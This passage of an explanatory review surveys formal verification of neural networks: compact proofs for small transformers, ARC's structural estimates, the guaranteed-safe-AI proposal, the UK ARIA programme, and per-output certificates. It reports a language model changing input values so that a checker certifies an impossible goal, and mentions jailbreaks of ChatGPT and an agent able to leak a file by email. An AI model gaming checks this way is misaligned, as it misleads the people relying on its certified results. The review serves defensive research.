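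$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{s(q,t_i)}\,C(t_i,j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{s(q,t_i)}}+D(q,j).$$

Here $s$ determines the attention each number gets, $C$ is what a number adds to each answer if it gets all the attention, and $D$ is a direct effect of the last number. All three are 64-by-64 tables that anyone can calculate from the weights.

In the trained models, $s$ rises by about 1.24 for each step up in $t$, almost regardless of $q$, so a number gets about $e^{1.24} \approx 3.4$ times as much attention as a number one smaller. For the input 12, 40, 37, 5, about 98% of the attention goes to 40. The table $C$ then copies the number that gets the most attention, because the entry for $j=t$ is on average about 22 higher than the others in its row. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only around 0.01% of inputs consist entirely of such small numbers. The values in $D$ are small and make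 little difference.

### Checking many inputs at once

The simplest proof is to run the model on all $64^4$, or 16,777,216, inputs and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations, and every extra number in the input multiplies the number of cases by 64.

A much shorter proof uses the form of the score. If $m$ is the right answer, a wrong answer $j$ scores lower than $m$ exactly when

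$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}h(t_i)<0,\qquad h(t)=e^{s(q,t)}\big[C(t,j)-C(t,m)+D(q,j)-D(q,m)\big].$$

To get this, subtract the two scores and multiply by the denominator, which is always positive. Each input number has its own term in the sum, so results for some inputs imply results for others. For the input 50, 12, 30, 7,

$$2\,[h(50)+h(12)+h(30)+h(7)]$$
$$=[h(50)+h(12)+h(12)+h(7)]+[h(50)+h(30)+h(30)+h(7)].$$

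If the model is right on 50, 12, 12, 7 and on 50, 30, 30, 7, both brackets in the second line are negative for every wrong answer. The model must then also be right on 50, 12, 30, 7.

The proof therefore only needs to check inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number. There are fewer than $64^3$, or 262,144, ways to choose these three numbers. The proof takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than running every input, and certifies an accuracy of 95.3% on average. This leaves about 787,000 inputs on which an average model might be wrong, while the true number of errors is about 13,000. Part of the gap comes from assuming the worst order for the numbers. In addition, one failed check leaves every input that depends on it uncertified.

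The computation saved grows quickly with the length of the input. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The shorter proof took under two minutes and certified an accuracy of at least 88.4% on average.

An even shorter proof has to avoid checking every combination of three numbers, which requires knowing what the tables contain. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, giving all the attention to the largest number usually puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead. Another number could favour a wrong answer by about 43 points if it got the same attention. If that number is one step below the largest, its smaller share of attention reduces this to about 13 points, which could still change the answer. If it is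 three steps below, only about 1 point remains, so it no longer matters which number it is.

The proof can therefore treat all numbers far enough below the largest as one case and assume the worst about them. For each pair of largest and last numbers, it sets a minimum gap, typically between 1 and 5, and counts an input as wrong if any smaller number is closer to the largest than that. This counts about 6.9% of inputs as wrong but leaves only a few thousand checks.

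Bounding parts of the calculation separately also loosens the combined bound because, as with interval arithmetic, two parts may reach their worst cases at different values of a number they share. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before taking the minimums. This raised the certified accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

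The table gives the main results. The ranges are standard deviations across the 151 models, and the operation counts are rounded to powers of two in the original.

| Strategy | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% ± 0.15 | 1.1 billion |
| Check three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% ± 0.9 | 16,000 |
| Treat small numbers as one case | 2 million | 70.2% ± 3.3 | 8,000 |
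| Also simplify the attention table | 4 million | 67.5% ± 3.5 | 4,000 |
| Also avoid multiplying out its error | 2 million | 31.6% ± 3.7 | 4,000 |

### Shorter proofs and understanding

The last column estimates how much of the model a proof leaves unexplained. Running every input treats the model as a list of 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about 1.1 billion values. Checking three numbers at a time needs little more than the three tables, which have 12,288 values in total. Across 102 strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values unexplained. Since 100 of these are variants of the same strategy, the correlation is only suggestive.

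Gross and colleagues could describe the attention table as one simple pattern plus a small error, but they did not understand how the weights produce the copying table, so they had to calculate that table in full. As a result, simplifying attention did little to shorten the whole proof.

Better understanding also tended to give tighter bounds. When the simple pattern described a model's attention table more accurately, a proof of the same length generally certified a higher accuracy. Across different strategies, however, shorter proofs usually gave weaker bounds, because a simpler description leaves out more of the model.

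### How small errors add up

Suppose that an explanation of a model leaves out 100 small terms, each of which adds or subtracts 0.1 from the right answer's lead. If the signs are unrelated, most of the terms cancel out, and the total is typically about

$$\sqrt{100}\times 0.1 = 1.$$

A proof that knows only the size of each term has to allow for all of them pointing the wrong way:

$$100\times 0.1=10.$$

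If the right answer leads by 5, the model will almost never be wrong, but the proof fails. Errors grow even faster when matrices are multiplied. If the bound for each of four matrices is three times too large, the bound for their product can be $3^4 = 81$ times too large.

This happened with the attention table, which is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix and tried to bound what was left. In the model they studied most closely, the leftover part changes the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85, while increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7. The $s$ above is this score divided by $\sqrt{32}$.

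The true figure of 1.85 is too small to change which number gets the most attention. But calculating it requires multiplying out all four matrices, which a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. Multiplying the largest possible effect of each matrix gave a bound of 43, equivalent to about six steps. A method that needs even less computation gave 2,732, more than the entire difference between 0 and 63.

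The strategy in the last row of the table uses a bound of 97 for this model, so it can guarantee which number gets the most attention only if the largest is about 14 above the others. Only about 40% of inputs have such a gap, which helps to explain the low certified accuracy.

Gross and colleagues suspect that larger networks will have the same problem, because there may be no short explanation of why errors don't build up from layer to layer. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens.

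### Later compact proofs

The transformers that find the largest number have no layers of ReLU neurons, which most networks use. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to networks that have a ReLU layer and learn addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Earlier researchers had described the algorithm these networks use, but not how the ReLU layer carries it out. The neurons together approximate an integral by adding up many samples of a curve. A proof can use this fact to bound the layer's error without going through every input.

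In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to settle a disagreement between two earlier teams' explanations of how a type of neural network works. These networks have one hidden layer and learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so 14,400 inputs are possible.

To test an explanation, the verifier builds an idealised network from it and calculates how much higher the right answer scores than any other in that network. It then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is too large for these differences to erase, the real network must also give the right answer. A wrong explanation can't make the verifier certify too high an accuracy, because the real network would differ more from the idealised one, which would weaken the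 bound.

Wu and colleagues obtained no useful bound from either of the earlier explanations. Using their own, which combines elements of both, they proved that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate, in a third of the time needed to run every input. These results would matter little for safety, since a computer can easily run all 14,400 inputs, but the comparison shows that the new explanation is more complete. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations that researchers have found by other methods.

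### Estimates from a network's structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' project, now works on estimates instead of proofs. In the example with 100 small terms, one could assume that the signs are unrelated unless something in the weights suggests otherwise. The estimated total would then be around 1 instead of 10, but it could be wrong.

*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes ARC's goal since 2025 as predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling does. ARC conjectures that a method that uses the network's structure can estimate anything sampling can, at least as well and with the same effort, if it also has information about how training produced the weights. If this is true, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. According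 to *Competing with sampling*, the explanation of the structure could be as large and as hard for people to understand as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested the idea on networks with random weights. The task is to find a network's average output over random inputs from a normal distribution. For one ReLU neuron, a formula gives the answer. If the neuron's sum $z$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

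$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,z)]=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.40\,\sigma.$$

With $\sigma=1$, sampling 10,000 inputs would give this average with a typical error of about 0.006.

In later layers, the sums are no longer exactly normal. The method therefore tracks each layer's averages, how its neurons vary together, and higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. It updates these layer by layer without running the network on any input. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate for wide networks but takes more computation.

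For networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare outputs. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such outputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use such estimates in training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would have to stay accurate during this training, because otherwise the training could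 lower the estimate without making the model safer.

The largest networks in these tests had 12 hidden layers and about 850,000 weights, roughly 100 times as many as Gross and colleagues' transformers. But their weights were random, and the accuracy guarantees hold on average over random weights, not for each network. Training gives the weights a structure that the method does not yet account for. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network eight neurons wide to imitate a random one, the trained network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

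### Translating transformers into automata

Agarwal and colleagues instead propose replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, which is easier to verify. A weighted automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that reads one symbol at a time and has a numerical weight for each move between states. Algorithms already exist for comparing such machines and checking their properties.

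The translation first rewrites attention as a step-by-step calculation. Attention is a weighted average, so a program can read the symbols in order and update the average and the total weight after each one. Both values depend on the last symbol, so unless that symbol is given in advance, the program would have to keep a separate pair of values for every possible last symbol.

To build the automaton, Agarwal and colleagues make a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, up to some length. Each entry is the model's output on the beginning and ending joined together. If a few patterns are enough to reproduce the whole table, an automaton with as many states as there are patterns can reproduce the model's outputs up to that length. Otherwise the automaton only approximates the model, and its error depends on how much of the table the patterns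 fail to reproduce.

The table grows exponentially with the length of the text. With 64 symbols and pieces of up to four symbols, it would have about 17 million rows and as many columns, so filling it in would take far more computation than running Gross and colleagues' model on every input. The theory covers single-layer transformers, and Agarwal and colleagues have not yet applied the method to a real transformer.

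## The proposal to prove advanced AI systems safe

Verifiers can so far handle only networks much smaller than a large language model. Some researchers nevertheless argue that developers should have to prove advanced AI systems safe before using them where a failure could be catastrophic. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes how this might work. Someone would have to prove that the network's effects, or the effects of each output, are acceptable, but nobody would have to understand the network itself.

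Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't give enough confidence, because testers can miss failures and real inputs may differ from the tested ones. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI to bridge building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and they credit a better theory of engineering with reducing that rate to below 0.4%.

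### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Such a guarantee has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, and other people can check this certificate. The test of VerticalCAS had small versions of all three: equations for the aircraft's motion, a required vertical separation, and programs such as CORA.

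Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited safety properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
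| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for failures using only outputs | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier can stop after a limited search and calculate how much it has left unchecked. A level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, though the proof may be too long for a person to read. Investigator agents that adapt their prompts to a language model's answers are at about level 4.

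### An example: screening DNA

One of the proposal's eight examples is an AI system that decides whether a given DNA sequence is safe to manufacture. The specification is to reject sequences that someone could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and to accept those with beneficial uses. The world model describes how a molecule's structure relates to disease.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't name a verifier for any of the examples, but here it would have to show that the risk from each accepted sequence is below a conservative limit. One way to write this condition is

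$$\max_{M\in\mathcal M} P_M(\text{harm}\mid s)\;\le\; r,$$

where $s$ is the sequence, $r$ is the highest acceptable risk and $\mathcal M$ is a set of plausible biological models. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, and three models put the risk from a sequence at 0.01%, 0.02% and 5%. The system must reject the sequence, even though the third model may be wrong. Adding more models to the set makes the guarantee more trustworthy but also makes the system reject more harmless sequences.

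The task is much easier if the specification only forbids a fixed list of known pathogens. The system then needs almost no biology, and Dalrymple and colleagues list machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens as a useful near-term project. But dangerous sequences that aren't on the list could still get through. To stop them, the specification has to mention harm, and the world model has to predict what an unfamiliar molecule will do in the body. If the world model is a neural network that nobody understands (level 1), the verifier can prove only that this network predicts little harm.

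### Can anyone build the world model?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. He argues that even with complete rules, it would be very hard to get data about the starting conditions that is accurate enough to prove strong guarantees. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that one biological proposal amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

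Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose someone proves that a system stays safe for $n$ steps according to the world model, and that the model has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step. The system will then stay safe in the real world with a probability of at least

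$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ and 1,000 steps, this is only 37%. Raising it to 99% would require an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 100,000. The value of $\varepsilon$ has to come from comparing the model with the world rather than from a proof, so the guarantee still depends on testing.

They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a dangerous system needs only one plan to succeed, while a safety proof has to cover everything its outputs might cause. More generally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This makes errors in the assumptions easier to find, but not less likely.

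People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable, so they suggest listing the things each person might do and proving the system safe for all of them. This can take a lot of computation. Even in the VerticalCAS test, no program checked every sequence of choices open to the pilot, and a chatbot's users have far more choices. Ruling out some behaviour shortens the list, but then the guarantee no longer holds if somebody behaves that way.

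### Can anyone specify harm?

A specification might require that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person and their situation, so the verifier would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

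A developer could write the specification in terms of something easier to measure than harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that this substitute may correlate with harm in normal situations but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. A developer could also learn the specification from data about people's preferences. But most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit several different sets of preferences equally well, and the learned specification is usually itself a model that nobody can interpret.

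They suggest stricter rules that are sufficient for safety, even if those rules also forbid some harmless actions. They also recommend specifying the behaviour of a whole system when its parts are hard to specify. For example, nobody can write down exactly which images show a pedestrian, but we can specify that a self-driving car must not hit anyone. The proof then needs a world model that includes pedestrians, so part of the difficulty moves from the specification to the world model.

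Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help with both problems. AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidate specifications conflict. They could also write proofs, which currently take a lot of expert work even for simple properties of ordinary software. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, makes a similar argument in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but expects AI systems to become much better at mathematics over the next decade and the threats to become more serious.

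This argument is strongest for proofs, because a simple program can check them even if an untrustworthy AI system wrote them. But no such program can confirm that a model of the human body is accurate, or that a specification matches what people mean by harm.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding agency, has a £59 million programme to develop this approach. It was first led by David Dalrymple and is due to run from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan by its new director, Nora Ammann, the programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and thereby to help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

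ARIA has since changed much of this plan. It had intended to give £18 million to one organisation to develop the necessary machine learning, but cancelled the grant in 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the capabilities would probably be developed without the programme's help. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing and checking proofs.

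ARIA then cancelled a second round of projects that would have applied the gatekeeper approach to physical systems. The original plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, but according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had proved this wrong. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on using AI to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

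The results so far are mostly foundations, and none that ARIA describes is a safety guarantee for a general-purpose AI system. ARIA has funded 22 theory projects to define languages in which people and AI systems can write world models, specifications and certificates. The projects are intended to produce a single definition about as long as a dissertation. One applied team, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that another applied team planned to analyse AI tools for managing business processes.

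ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further deadline for proposals on 31 October 2026, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team. This work has a precedent in HACMS, an earlier US military programme in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the software, and ARIA wants to find out whether AI can change that.

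Many of Dickson's objections don't apply to software, because a program's behaviour follows from its code much more directly than a drug's effects follow from its chemistry. Even for software, the world model can leave something out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

The change also means that many of the proofs will be about ordinary software and written by AI. A verified firewall could protect a power grid from an AI system that attacks it over the internet, but it would not stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice. *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports building verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

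The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a way to replace a neural network with verified software. In a small example, an automated method extracted the algorithm a network used to add numbers and wrote it in Python. The researchers then proved that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. The proof covers the algorithm, so the guarantee holds only if users run the verified code instead of the network. Nobody has extracted a complete program like this from a large language model.

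### Checking each output

A developer can check each of a model's outputs before anyone acts on it, without proving anything about the model itself. The certificate then covers one design or action, which is often far easier to specify than everything the model might do.

*Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) tests this on designs for drones, DNA strands, electronic filters and drug particles, and on calculations about pairs of orbiting stars or black holes. A language model proposes a design, and an ordinary program checks it against published equations. If the design fails, the program reports which requirement it broke and by how much, and the model tries again. The process ends with a verdict of "certified", "impossible" or "unknown".

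Vyas and Stoev wrote ten achievable goals and five impossible ones for each of the five fields. Without the checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced valid designs for 26 of the 50 achievable goals. With the checker, the program certified 44. Of the other six, three ended without a verdict, two ran out of time, and the model wrongly declared one impossible. Some of the improvement comes from letting the model retry after an error. They report that more capable models reach a verdict more often, but that a weaker model can't make the certificates less reliable.

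That reliability depends on how the checker gets its numbers. One impossible goal gave two objects with masses 36 and 29 times the Sun's and asked the model to verify that their "chirp mass" was 50. This quantity, which affects the gravitational waves they produce, is

$$M_c=\frac{(m_1m_2)^{3/5}}{(m_1+m_2)^{1/5}}.$$

Masses of 36 and 29 give a chirp mass of 28.1. But if the checker lets the model enter the masses, the model can change both to 57.4, which gives a chirp mass of 50. The checker then certifies a correct calculation that uses the wrong masses. This kind of substitution succeeded in 10 of 15 trials when the model was set to choose its most likely words.

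Vyas and Stoev's solution takes every fixed quantity directly from the goal and lets the model choose only what the goal leaves open. The program calculates the result itself. The table shows how many impossible goals each version falsely certified.

| Test | Model can enter fixed values | Program takes fixed values from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, more random answers | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
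| Astrophysics, deliberate fault in the checker | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All five fields, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| All five fields, Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

If the 80 trials had been independent random samples, finding no false certificates would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of false certificates was below about 4%. The program's design is stronger evidence, because it gives the model no way to change a fixed value. The certificate is still reliable only if the program reads the goal correctly and the equations are accurate. A drug particle that satisfies the equations can fail in the laboratory because of forces the equations omit.

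### Certificates for language-model pipelines

Many uses of language models have no equations to check against. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) therefore uses Lean, a proof-checking program, to certify the calculations around the model. He aims to prove that the system followed a stated rule in producing a diagnosis, not that the diagnosis is correct.

A medical system might split its recommendation into separate claims and report 95% support, even though a drug label it retrieved contradicts one of them. Koomullil's certificate counts evidence against claims as well as for them, and blocks the answer if the contradicted claims carry too much weight. The proof covers the counting and the blocking rule, but machine learning models still split the answer into claims and decide whether a document contradicts each one. The certificate assumes they do this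 correctly.

In a test on questions about short documents, the method caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers. To catch them all, a simpler method based on text similarity had to wrongly block at least 26.6% of answers. These figures come from a final run with a fixed procedure, after he had revised the hypotheses in earlier versions.

Another certificate covers actions by AI agents. The agent proposes an action, such as deleting a file, and a small program allows it only if it meets conditions written in advance. The program blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, short of his 95% target, and blocked no harmless ones. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The unsafe actions that the program allowed got through because of gaps in the written conditions, which the proofs could not detect.

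Koomullil also gives a formula for how much an input can change before some stage of the pipeline might make a different decision. If stage $j$ multiplies any change by at most $g_j$, and stage $i$ can tolerate a change of up to $m_i$, the limit is

$$B=\min_i \frac{m_i}{\prod_{j<i} g_j}.$$

Suppose three stages can tolerate changes of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the first two multiply changes by up to 2 and 3. The limit for the whole system is the smallest of 0.5, 0.4/2 and 0.3/(2 × 3), which is 0.05, because the first two stages could turn a change of 0.05 into one of 0.3 before it reaches the third. The guarantee therefore gets weaker with every stage that magnifies changes.

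Checking outputs one at a time can't catch every failure. If a false claim appears consistently in the model's answers and in the documents it retrieves, Koomullil's certificates won't detect it. A series of individually acceptable actions can also cause harm that the checker misses, unless the specification covers the whole series. For example, an agent with permission to read a confidential file and to send emails could leak the file's contents in an email. To catch the leak, the checker would have to track what the agent had read and recognise the same information in the email, even if reworded.
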